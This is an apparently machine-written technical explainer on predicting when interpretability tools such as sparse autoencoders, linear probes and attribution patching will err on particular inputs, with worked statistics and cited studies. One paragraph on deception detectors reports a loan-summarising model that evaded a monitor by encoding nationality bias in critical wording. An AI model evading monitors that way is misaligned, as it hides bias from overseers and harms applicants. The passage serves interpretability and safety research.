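# Predicting where an interpretability method will fail on a given input

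## What interpretability tools report, and what counts as a failure on one input

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes internally and why it produces its outputs. Its tools take a network and an input and return a description, which may be a list of concepts that seem to be active, a verdict such as "this request is harmful", or a score for how much some word or internal component mattered. On some inputs the description is wrong. A failure forecast is a prediction of whether, or how badly, a tool will err on a given input. It is made before anyone compares the tool's output with a more trusted measurement, called the reference measurement.

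A detector for harmful requests shows why such forecasts might be possible. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained detectors on the internals of four open language models, using 450 example prompts, and ran them on 2,474 prompts from other sources. The detectors flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. They flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound dangerous, even though the training prompts deliberately included many such requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

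Someone who knew nothing about the detectors' internals could predict fairly well which prompts would cause false alarms by sorting them into ordinary and alarming-sounding ones. A failure region is a describable set of inputs, like the alarming-sounding prompts here, on which a tool errs much more often than elsewhere. However, the labels "benign" and "toxic" come from the benchmark's moderation, so some of the false alarms may be correct verdicts on mislabelled prompts.

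### Activations, and two tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Tsatsos used, an activation has 4,096 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to this problem. A researcher can break the network into simpler parts and work out what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it.

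The sparse autoencoder (SAE) belongs to the first approach. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, almost all of them zero on any one input. Each strength belongs to a latent, an entry in a large learned dictionary with its own direction d. The decoder adds the directions back up, each multiplied by its strength, to give a rebuilt activation x̂:

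x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one understandable thing, and they label it by looking at the texts on which it is strong. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising or capping the number of non-zero strengths. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these aims conflict, because a heavy penalty loses information and a light one leaves long lists of active latents that people find harder to read.

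The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the decoder leaves out. An SAE fails on an input when this error is large. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE rebuilds it as (3, 3). The error is (0, 1), and its squared length is 1, which is 4% of the activation's squared length of 25. Whether 4% is large is a convention, which an analyst settles with a cut-off or by comparison with the error on typical inputs. The reconstruction error does not reveal whether the latents have misleading labels, a separate fault that can occur even when the SAE rebuilds the activation almost perfectly.

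A linear probe starts from the concept. The researcher collects inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it, records the activations, and fits one weight per entry, so that a weighted sum separates the two groups:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The verdict is "yes" when the score exceeds a threshold. Tsatsos's detectors are probes of this kind that use logistic regression. A score of zero corresponds to an estimated probability of one half, and the figures above use zero as the threshold. The score depends only on the activation's component along the direction of the weights, so two activations that differ greatly in other directions can get the same verdict.

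A probe fails on an input when its verdict disagrees with the correct label, either as a false alarm or as a miss. A probe that gives the correct verdict for a bad reason has not failed on that input. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a well-known case in which probes trained to recognise true statements failed on negated ones. They are suspected of having learned something that merely accompanied truth in the training data. Such a probe may well give correct verdicts on plain statements, so its defect causes failures only on negated ones. Much of forecasting consists of finding defects like this before encountering the inputs that expose them.

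### Tools that measure cause

SAEs and probes describe what an activation contains, but not whether the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the technique with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component gives a map of where the model handles the landmark. The technique is also called interchange intervention, commonly when the patch tests whether an internal site carries a variable named in a proposed account of the model.

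Write M for the output measure (say, how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome"), a for the original activation and δ for the change that the patch makes to it. The effect is then

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Each component needs its own run. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) needs 1,024 patched runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces them with a gradient, the rate at which M changes as each entry of the activation changes. One backward pass through the network supplies the gradients for all components together, and the estimate for each component is

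Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

This treats M as a straight line from a to a + δ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines the error as Δ − Δ̂, which comes from the curvature that the straight line leaves out. For example, suppose M is a² and the patch raises the activation from 1 to 2. The true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 and the error is 1.

Attribution patching fails on an input when its estimate differs enough from the patched result to mislead about the size or sign of a component's effect, or about its rank among components. The patched result is itself a limited measure of importance. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that needs both A and B. Copying A's activation from a working run into a broken one doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still broken. Copying A's activation from the broken run into the working one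 destroys the behaviour. A therefore looks irrelevant in the first experiment and essential in the second, and both results are correct. Real networks also have backup components that compensate when another component is disrupted, so patching can understate the disrupted component's importance. An attribution-patching estimate should therefore be scored against a patch that uses the same pair of prompts in the same direction, but agreement with that patch does not show that the component is important in any wider sense.

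### Scores for words and pixels

Input attributions assign credit to the parts of the input itself. For an input x, the method returns one score φ per word, pixel or other feature. Many methods aim for a property called completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its output on a baseline input x′, such as a black image or an empty sentence:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

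Two baselines can lead to different divisions of credit among the same features without either result being wrong. Suppose a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients, a standard method that adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, gives each feature half the credit if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), the output still rises from 0 to 1, but the second feature gets all the credit because the first has not changed.

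Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They argue that when two methods disagree about a prediction, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That seems right, but a method can still fail on a given input. Once an analyst has defined what it means to remove a feature, they can remove it and rerun the model, and scores that conflict with the measured result have failed on that input. The analyst has to state the removal rule first, because a different rule can turn a failure into a success.

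### Whether anyone can check

The use of a forecast depends heavily on how hard it is to find out the error directly.

Anyone who has run an SAE on an input has both x and x̂, and can subtract them to get the exact reconstruction error. Forecasting is therefore least useful for this kind of error, even though *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) showed that these errors are highly predictable. Their predictability still gives insight into what SAEs miss, and may make it possible to estimate the errors of an SAE that nobody has trained yet.

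Measuring the error of attribution patching takes one patched run per component and input. The analyst can use a forecast to pick out the few estimates most likely to be wrong and check those with patched runs. The forecast is also easy to test if the analyst patches a random sample of the estimates it did not flag. The same approach works for a harm detector, with human labelling in place of patched runs, although people may disagree about the labels.

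For a probe meant to detect deception by an AI system, there may be no reference to check its output against. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. In one of their cases, a model is trained to summarise loan applications, with a reward that favours certain nationalities and a monitor that penalises any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing something deliberately, or may have acquired a habit of phrasing with no plan behind it. Unless we know which, we can't say whether a deception detector that doesn't flag its summaries has failed.

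A good forecast would be most valuable when labels are missing, since the user has no other warning. It is also hardest to check then, because checking it requires those labels. People can test the forecast on simpler cases with known answers, and then argue that the result carries over.

### Systematic error and noise

Forecasting works only on errors that follow a pattern. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a ...", and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a systematic error, which its owner can subtract.

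The definition needs some adjusting for neural networks, because the same prompt in the same network gives the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the same probe then gives the same output. If we tested for systematic error by repeating one input, every error would count as systematic, so we need to compare different inputs instead. An error is systematic to the extent that someone can predict it on new inputs from features of those inputs, and the rest is noise.

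Errors can be noise in this sense even when they are deterministic. If a tool errs whenever a cryptographic hash of the prompt (a scrambled fingerprint of the text) is even, the prompt determines its errors, but a forecaster who does not know the rule will do no better than chance. Similarly, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader with limited computing power can extract none of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that counts only the information a restricted class of predictors can extract. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses that measure to quantify how hard a dataset is for a given family of models.

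Calling a method's errors "noise" means only that a particular forecaster couldn't predict them from a particular set of features. If a linear forecaster can't predict a probe's mistakes, a more flexible one may, or the linear one may succeed with activations from another layer. A failed forecast is therefore weak evidence that the errors have no pattern.

### R-squared and AUROC

Two numbers come up constantly in this literature. R-squared applies when the forecast is a quantity, such as the size of a reconstruction error. It compares the forecast's squared mistakes with those of a lazy rival that predicts the average every time:

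R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast mistakes) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose the true errors on four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3. Forecasting that average for every input gives squared mistakes of 4, 1, 0 and 9, which add up to 14. A forecast of 2, 2, 3 and 5 has squared mistakes that add up to 2, so its R-squared is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasting the average every time scores 0. *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* (Chicco, Warrens and Jurman, 2021) points out that a negative value means the forecast did worse than the average. Forecasting 6, 3, 2 and 1 for the same inputs gives about −2.7.

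AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) applies when the tool either failed on an input or did not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher forecast score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

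AUROC depends only on how a forecast ranks inputs, so it can't be used to choose a threshold or to tell how many of the flagged inputs are real failures. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are failures, a forecast that flags 9 of them and a tenth of the other 990 produces 108 flags, of which 99 are false.

Papers also use AUROC to score the tool itself. Tsatsos's probes separated toxic prompts from alarming but benign ones with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the model. This AUROC measures how well the probes rank requests by harm. Scoring a forecast of the probes' mistakes would require a separate AUROC, which would measure how well the forecast separates the inputs the probes misclassified from those they classified correctly.

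## How to build a failure forecast and check that it works

A failure forecast is usually a small statistical model trained on inputs for which a tool's error has already been measured. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon built one for an input attribution method, and their paper, *Selective Explanations* (2024), covers most of the steps.

### The reference measurement and the sample

The reference measurement was the Shapley value. To compute it for one feature, the analyst adds that feature to every possible subset of the others, records how much the model's output changes each time, and takes a weighted average. With d features, this takes 2^d runs of the model, which is 4,096 runs for 12 features and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 58. The tool under test was a second model that estimates all the Shapley values in one run.

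The best available reference usually takes too much compute to run on thousands of inputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore trained the forecast on rough Shapley estimates from a limited number of random samples, and used a far more compute-intensive calculation only for the final test. This works when the rough reference's errors are random, since they tend to average out in the fit. The risk is greater when the rough reference errs in the same direction as the tool, because the forecast then learns to rate inputs as reliable when both are wrong.

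The analyst next runs the tool and the reference on a sample of inputs and records the error on each, either as a number, such as the squared difference between the two sets of scores, or as a yes-or-no label for failure. A number preserves more information, while a label fits the decision a user has to make but needs a cut-off fixed in advance. The sample should exclude the tool's training inputs, because its errors on them are often unusually small. It also has to be large enough to contain failures. A tool that fails 1% of the time will fail on only about ten of 1,000 inputs.

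### What goes into the forecast

Activations are the richest source of information for a failure forecast, since they hold what the network has computed about the input. Gradients are a natural choice for tools that already rely on them, though they require a backward pass. A forecast can also use simple features, such as the input's length, the identity or frequency of its tokens, and the norm (overall length) of the activation vector. Such a forecast takes almost no computation and describes failure regions that are easy to understand, such as "long inputs" or "rare words".

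Another option is to measure how much copies of the tool disagree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained 20 copies of their low-compute explainer from different random starting points and used the variance of their scores to forecast failure. This method needs no reference measurement, but it misses flaws that the copies share.

A failure forecast should start with easily measured facts, such as response length or token frequency, because they often account for most of its accuracy. *HalluCXR* (2026) forecast when models that describe chest X-rays would invent findings. Response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.843, and adding three other kinds of information, including the model's confidence, raised it only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors of false statements by language models. Both studies concern a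 model's errors, but simple facts can also predict an interpretability tool's errors. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that an SAE's reconstruction error is lower on more common short sequences of tokens. A forecast of SAE error that uses activations should therefore have to beat one based on token frequency before anyone concludes that the activations add information.

Whether a forecast appears to work can depend on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe of a model's internal states to predict which families of physics problems would expose the model's sensitivity to shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier using word counts, but only 0.033 higher than that of a forecast fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible continuations. With 135 families, the 95% interval for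 that last difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the advantage may be zero. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports each probe's gain over the strongest baseline, which is a sensible convention for such cases.

A forecast can be less accurate than a simple measurement, such as token count, and still add information to it. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), which predicted how many separate propositions a sentence contains, token count had a correlation of 0.81 with the answer, higher than two of the three probes. The probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 after controlling for length. The direct way to check for added information is to fit one forecast to the simple measurements and another to the same measurements plus activations, then compare them on the same held-out inputs. *Confidence Without Cause* made this comparison and found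 that adding internal states to its combined baseline raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for the gain just included zero.

### Fitting the model

Forecasts usually start with linear regression to predict the size of an error, or logistic regression to predict whether the method fails, with a penalty on large weights. An activation has thousands of entries, and the sample may contain only a few hundred failures, so a more flexible model can easily overfit to them.

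A forecast can also use a few readable inputs, though it will usually be less accurate. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) predicted when GPT-2 small, an early language model, would fail to work out which person in a sentence receives something. A single SAE latent gave an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.929 for the 768 numbers of the raw activation and 0.933 for all 24,576 latents. Since using all the latents hardly improved on the raw activation, the reason to use latents here is that people can inspect a single one.

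Several choices in this step can leak information from the test set. An analyst who tries every layer and reports the one with the best test score will overstate the forecast's accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data. The constants that put activation entries on a common scale and the penalty on the weights also need to be chosen this way.

### Holding out whole sources

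The most common test holds out a random fraction of the inputs. Suppose a sample has 500 prompts from each of two sources, and the tool errs on 200 prompts from the first and 10 from the second. A forecast that uses only the source gets an AUROC of about 0.79 on a random split. Within either source its AUROC is 0.5, and it has no basis for predicting errors on a third source.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the size of this problem for probes that detect malicious prompts. A failure forecast fitted to activations is the same kind of classifier with a different label. On random splits of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin trained it on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out, the AUROC across all such tests was 0.912. For probes on three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

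Part of the gap seems to arise because the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the raw activation 89% of the time. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so for those, identifying the source also revealed the label. However, the gap was also substantial on datasets that mixed the two. Removing the SAE latents that looked like dataset shortcuts barely changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap.

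The experiment also supports starting with a simple model. A small neural network had an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports a similar fall with a mix of 29 datasets, from 0.998 on random splits to between 0.81 and 0.92 for five probe designs.

The right data to hold out depends on how people will use the forecast, as *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) argues for evaluations in general. A random split is the right test if the forecast will only be used on more of the same data, but an auditor can rarely count on that. To test the forecast on a new kind of mistake, the analyst can hold one kind out of training, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) did by training on four types of error and testing on the fifth.

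At the very least, closely related inputs should stay on the same side of the split. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps both answers to a question together, since a probe could otherwise exploit their shared wording. By this standard, the SAE result of Engels and colleagues is somewhat weaker than it looks, because they randomly split about 247,000 token activations from the same 300 texts.

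Treating related inputs as independent also makes a result look more certain than it is. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tested whether written descriptions of a robot-control model's internal features could predict when those features would be active in video clips. The correct descriptions beat shuffled ones by 0.17 in AUROC. The 95% interval was 0.10 to 0.24 when the analysis resampled only clips, and −0.01 to 0.35 when it also resampled the 12 feature-and-task pairs the clips belonged to. A claim about new features should use the second interval.

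Testing on held-out sources will still understate the drop on new data if the available datasets resemble one another. It also doesn't measure how well the forecast would work against someone trying to defeat it.

### Null tests

A null test repeats the whole analysis in a setting where the supposed pattern cannot exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem and that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights.

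The easiest null test shuffles the labels. For a failure forecast, the analyst deals out the measured errors to the wrong inputs at random, refits the forecast and scores it again. After B repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 shuffled runs match the real forecast, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty runs are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the real forecast.

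This test is easy to pass. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorted texts into ten emotions was 63.6% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 10.6% with shuffled labels, about what guessing would give, but a classifier using only word counts reached 54.6%. The probe therefore beat the shuffled labels by 53 points and the word counts by 9. An analyst can make the test harder by shuffling errors only within each source. The shuffled forecasts can then still learn which sources are difficult, so the real forecast has to predict more than that to beat them.

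Randomising the network is a more demanding test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to detect positive and negative film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and compared them with probes on 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers gave distinguishable results. A random network still preserves a lot of information about which words are in the text, and a probe can use it.

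The analyst can apply this test to a failure forecast by keeping the measured errors and replacing the activations with those of a random network. A forecast that works equally well with both sets of activations may still be good at finding failures. The result undermines only the claim that the forecast detects something the trained network computes, and suggests that more easily computed facts about the text would predict the failures just as well.

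The paper also lists partial versions, such as re-randomising a single block of layers or using a half-trained model, and each tests a different claim. It suggests randomly rotating the activations too, but this would leave an ordinary linear forecast almost unchanged, so it is useful mainly for testing claims about individual entries in the activation vector.

### Error against coverage

A forecast that has passed these tests can be used for selective prediction, in which the user accepts the tool's output when the forecast risk is below a threshold and sets it aside otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the user accepts the output.

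Suppose a tool errs on 1,000 of 10,000 inputs, and a forecast flags 2,000 inputs, including 800 of those errors. Coverage is 80%, and the other 200 errors are among the 8,000 unflagged inputs.

| Method of flagging | Errors among the 8,000 accepted | Errors among the 2,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At random (on average) | 800 (10%) | 200 (10%) |
| With the forecast | 200 (2.5%) | 800 (40%) |
| With perfect ranking | 0 (0%) | 1,000 (50%) |

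The forecast cuts the error rate among accepted inputs by three quarters. It also makes checking more productive, since 40% of flagged inputs are real failures instead of 10%. Still, most flagged inputs are ones the tool got right, and the forecast misses 200 errors.

Changing the threshold changes both the coverage and the error rate, and plotting error rate against coverage gives a curve. For random flagging, the curve is flat at 10%. For perfect ranking, it stays at zero up to 90% coverage, then climbs to 10% at full coverage, because the only inputs left to accept are errors. The curve for a real forecast usually falls between these two.

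Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew these curves for four datasets, setting the threshold on separate calibration data. At 50% coverage, the mean squared error of the accepted explanations fell from 0.032 to 0.007 on a set of toxic and harmless texts, and from 0.11 to 0.07 on restaurant and business reviews. On a table of facts about news articles, it fell only from 0.032 to 0.025. For the two text datasets, the learned forecast came close to perfect ranking. However, the test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, so these results don't show how well the forecasts would work on data from a new source.

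### The gap to perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analysed why real curves fall short. If a tool is right on a share a of all inputs, perfect ranking gives an accuracy of 1 at any coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond it. The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy among accepted inputs. In the example above, it is 2.5 percentage points at 80% coverage. They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

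- Noise in the correct answers, as when people disagree about whether a request is harmful. No forecast can remove it.
- Approximation error, meaning that the tool itself falls short of the best possible classifier on the accepted inputs.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost because the forecast accepts the wrong inputs for a given coverage.
- Sampling error from a finite test set, which halves when the test set becomes four times as large.
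- A remainder that covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

This applies directly to probes and other tools whose output is either right or wrong, but not to the size of a reconstruction error. The sum is only an upper limit and its terms interact, so they aren't percentages of the gap. The list is most useful for working out what to fix.

A better forecast reduces the ranking error term, but calibration, a common remedy, mostly leaves it unchanged. Calibration adjusts scores so that, for example, inputs with a stated risk of 30% fail 30% of the time. Suppose a forecast gives two inputs risks of 0.9 and 0.6, and calibration lowers them to 0.45 and 0.3. The new scores may be closer to the true failure rates, but the first input still ranks as riskier, so at any fixed coverage the user accepts the same inputs as before.

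Rabanser and Papernot tested this on a 100-class image dataset. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that can reorder inputs slightly, made the stated confidence much more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can reorder inputs a lot, reduced the gap most.

They also describe a test for remaining ranking error, which is to train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes and check whether it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does. A failure forecast for a probe is a second model of this kind, so an obvious baseline is the distance of the probe's score from its threshold. If the forecast beats that baseline on held-out sources, the probe's score was ranking some of its mistakes badly. If it doesn't, the ranking may already be nearly as good as possible, or the forecast may lack the right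 information.

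## Sparse autoencoders: forecasting which inputs are badly reconstructed

Reconstruction error is the easiest failure to build a forecast for, because an analyst can measure it on hundreds of thousands of inputs without labelling any of them. Engels and colleagues measured these errors in 2024 and found that a weighted sum of an activation's entries predicts most of the variation in the size of its error.

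They studied three open language models (Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) using SAEs that other researchers had released. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 positions of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately, so position alone would have predicted part of the error. Of the remaining 247,000 or so activations, they used 150,000 to fit each forecast and the other 97,000 to score it.

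### The size of the error

The simplest forecast is a linear regression from the activation x to the squared length of the error e = x − x̂:

‖e‖² ≈ a · x + c

Engels and colleagues report R-squared values of 0.70 to 0.95 across their SAEs, so the figure of above 90% in their abstract describes the better cases. R-squared is low in the first few layers, stays between about 0.8 and 0.95 through most of the network, and drops steeply in the last few layers. The forecast was generally less accurate for SAEs with more latents and for those with fewer latents active on each token.

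A weighted sum can sometimes match a squared length exactly. Suppose the error consists of two features that the SAE has not learned, where a feature is a direction that the network uses to represent something. The features are at right angles, and whenever they are present, the first has strength 2 and the second has strength 3. The error is then (2, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 3), with a squared length of 4, 9 or 13. A weighted sum of the two coordinates, with weights 2 and 3, gives the same numbers because each feature adds a fixed amount. The match is worse when strengths vary. For example, a feature that may be absent, or present with strength 1 or 3, gives squared lengths of 0, 1 and 9, which do not lie on a straight line when plotted against strength.

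Engels and colleagues therefore take the high R-squared as a sign that the errors consist mostly of nearly perpendicular features that the SAE has not learned. This is plausible, but R-squared would also be high, whatever the errors consisted of, if their size depended on something the activation encodes linearly, such as the topic of the text.

They also compared the forecast with four simpler ones on Gemma 2 9B SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Each simpler forecast used either the current token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length, or the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicted the next token. All four did clearly worse than the forecast from the full activation in most layers. In the first few layers, token identity did best, probably because those layers mostly process each token separately.

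A stronger baseline would include the preceding tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* found that in GPT-2 small, the last three tokens of a text alone usually produce an activation close to the one from the full text. A table of short token sequences might therefore match some of the forecast's accuracy.

### From a small SAE to a larger one

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the errors of a small SAE predict those of a larger one on the same tokens. They used SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents per token, and fitted one number, c, for each pair:

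‖e_large‖² ≈ c ‖e_small‖²

R-squared was high for all pairs, though it fell as the difference in size grew. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are therefore mostly the ones that a larger SAE reconstructs badly too.

This is the most practical of their forecasts. The constant c only rescales the errors, so a researcher can rank tokens by expected error without knowing c. Someone planning to train a large SAE could train a small one first to find out which texts the large one is likely to still reconstruct badly.

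### The direction of the error

The remaining forecast predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix B with one row for each entry of the error:

e ≈ Bx + b

R-squared ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, which the abstract summarises as "about half". It was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents.

These figures are averages over the entries of the vector. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such an average can differ from the share of the total error that the forecast explains. Suppose an error has two entries with variances of 99 and 1, and the forecast explains 10% of the first and 90% of the second. The average R-squared is 0.5, but the forecast explains about 11% of the total variance.

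A more basic objection is that the error, x − x̂, contains the activation by construction, so we should expect the activation to predict at least some of it. If an SAE always returned zero, its error would equal x, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. Shrinkage, the tendency of an SAE's reconstructions to be shorter than the original activations, is a milder form of this problem. If an SAE always returned 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x, and the forecast would again be perfect, but we would learn little from it about what the SAE misses.

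Engels and colleagues found that the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. They then measured the cosine between the predicted error and the activation, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine was about 0.5, whereas it would be close to 1 if the forecast were only undoing uniform shrinkage. Most of the predicted error is therefore at right angles to the activation.

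The check doesn't rule out shrinkage that differs between directions. Suppose an SAE rebuilds (4, 1) as (3.8, 0.5). The error, (0.2, 0.5), comes entirely from shrinkage of 5% in one direction and 50% in the other, but its cosine with the activation is only about 0.59. If the SAE shrinks the two directions by the same percentages on every input, a linear map will predict its errors perfectly.

I think this narrows the result but doesn't make it trivial. An SAE that consistently loses half of the component along some direction has a systematic error there, and the regression reveals it. But it would be a mistake to attribute all of the predictable error to concepts missing from the dictionary.

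### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part of each error that the regression predicts, Bx + b, the linear error, and they call the rest the nonlinear error.

A small example shows how each can arise. Suppose an SAE has learned a feature along the first axis and nothing along the second. It rebuilds (3, 4) as (3, 0), and the error is always the input's second entry, which a matrix can pick out. Now suppose the SAE also drops the first feature whenever its strength is below 1. The error along the first axis is 0.8 when the strength is 0.8, and 0 when the strength is 3. No linear map can reproduce this, because the error rises with the strength and then falls to zero at 1.

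In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as the dictionary grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. Almost all the improvement from a larger dictionary came from lower linear error. In other layers, the nonlinear share also fell slightly.

To explain this, Engels and colleagues propose that an SAE's error has three sources:

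e = features not yet learned + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is information spread over so many directions that a few latents can't capture it. The SAE adds the introduced error itself, for example by giving a feature the wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction. A larger dictionary adds missing features but leaves the other two sources of error mostly unchanged. If the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error, then only the linear error should shrink as the dictionary grows. This would also explain why the errors of larger SAEs are harder to predict.

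They tested the method on artificial activations with known answers. They took an SAE's reconstructions, which are exact sums of known latents, and passed them through the SAE again. Noise added to the input stood in for the dense part, and noise added to the output stood in for introduced error. The method's estimates correlated with the amounts of added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise, so it depends on real features being arranged somewhat like SAE latents.

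Three further tests compared the two parts of real errors:

- The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error. By the reasoning above, this suggests that it contains fewer unlearned features.
- A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. A language model's descriptions of the latents were also about five percentage points less accurate for the nonlinear error.
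- Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's output about as much as its size would suggest.

These differences are all in the expected direction, but five percentage points is a modest gap for two supposedly different kinds of error. Another result fits the explanation less well. When Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best latents, the total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. If the encoder's mistakes were the main source of nonlinear error, a better encoder should have reduced it. The fault could still lie in the directions of the latents, which the search did not alter.

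*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the nonlinear error is simply whatever one linear regression failed to predict, so it need not consist of nonlinear features. The survey is also cautious about the idea of a permanent floor. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained share of variance, where m is the number of latents:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

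This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for 1,048,576. The share approaches 18.6% as the dictionary grows without limit, but that figure is an extrapolation beyond any SAE measured, and a different method might do better.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with SAEs trained only on clinical text, again for Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, but the length and direction of the errors were harder to predict, and a larger share of the error was nonlinear. This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of features a better-trained SAE could learn. Forecasts of this kind are therefore likely to become less accurate as SAEs improve.

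### What the forecast adds to a measurement

A forecast adds little as a warning of bad reconstructions, because the error can be measured directly. It also saves little computation. The forecast takes a few thousand multiplications and an encoder with 131,000 latents takes hundreds of millions, but producing the activation that both need takes billions.

The forecast's accuracy matters mainly because it shows that the errors depend on the content of the text. Unlike random errors, such errors tend not to cancel out when an analyst averages over many inputs. For example, if an SAE reconstructs legal questions less accurately than medical ones, an analyst comparing the two may find some concepts rarer in the legal questions only because the SAE missed them. Adding more questions of both kinds will not correct this.

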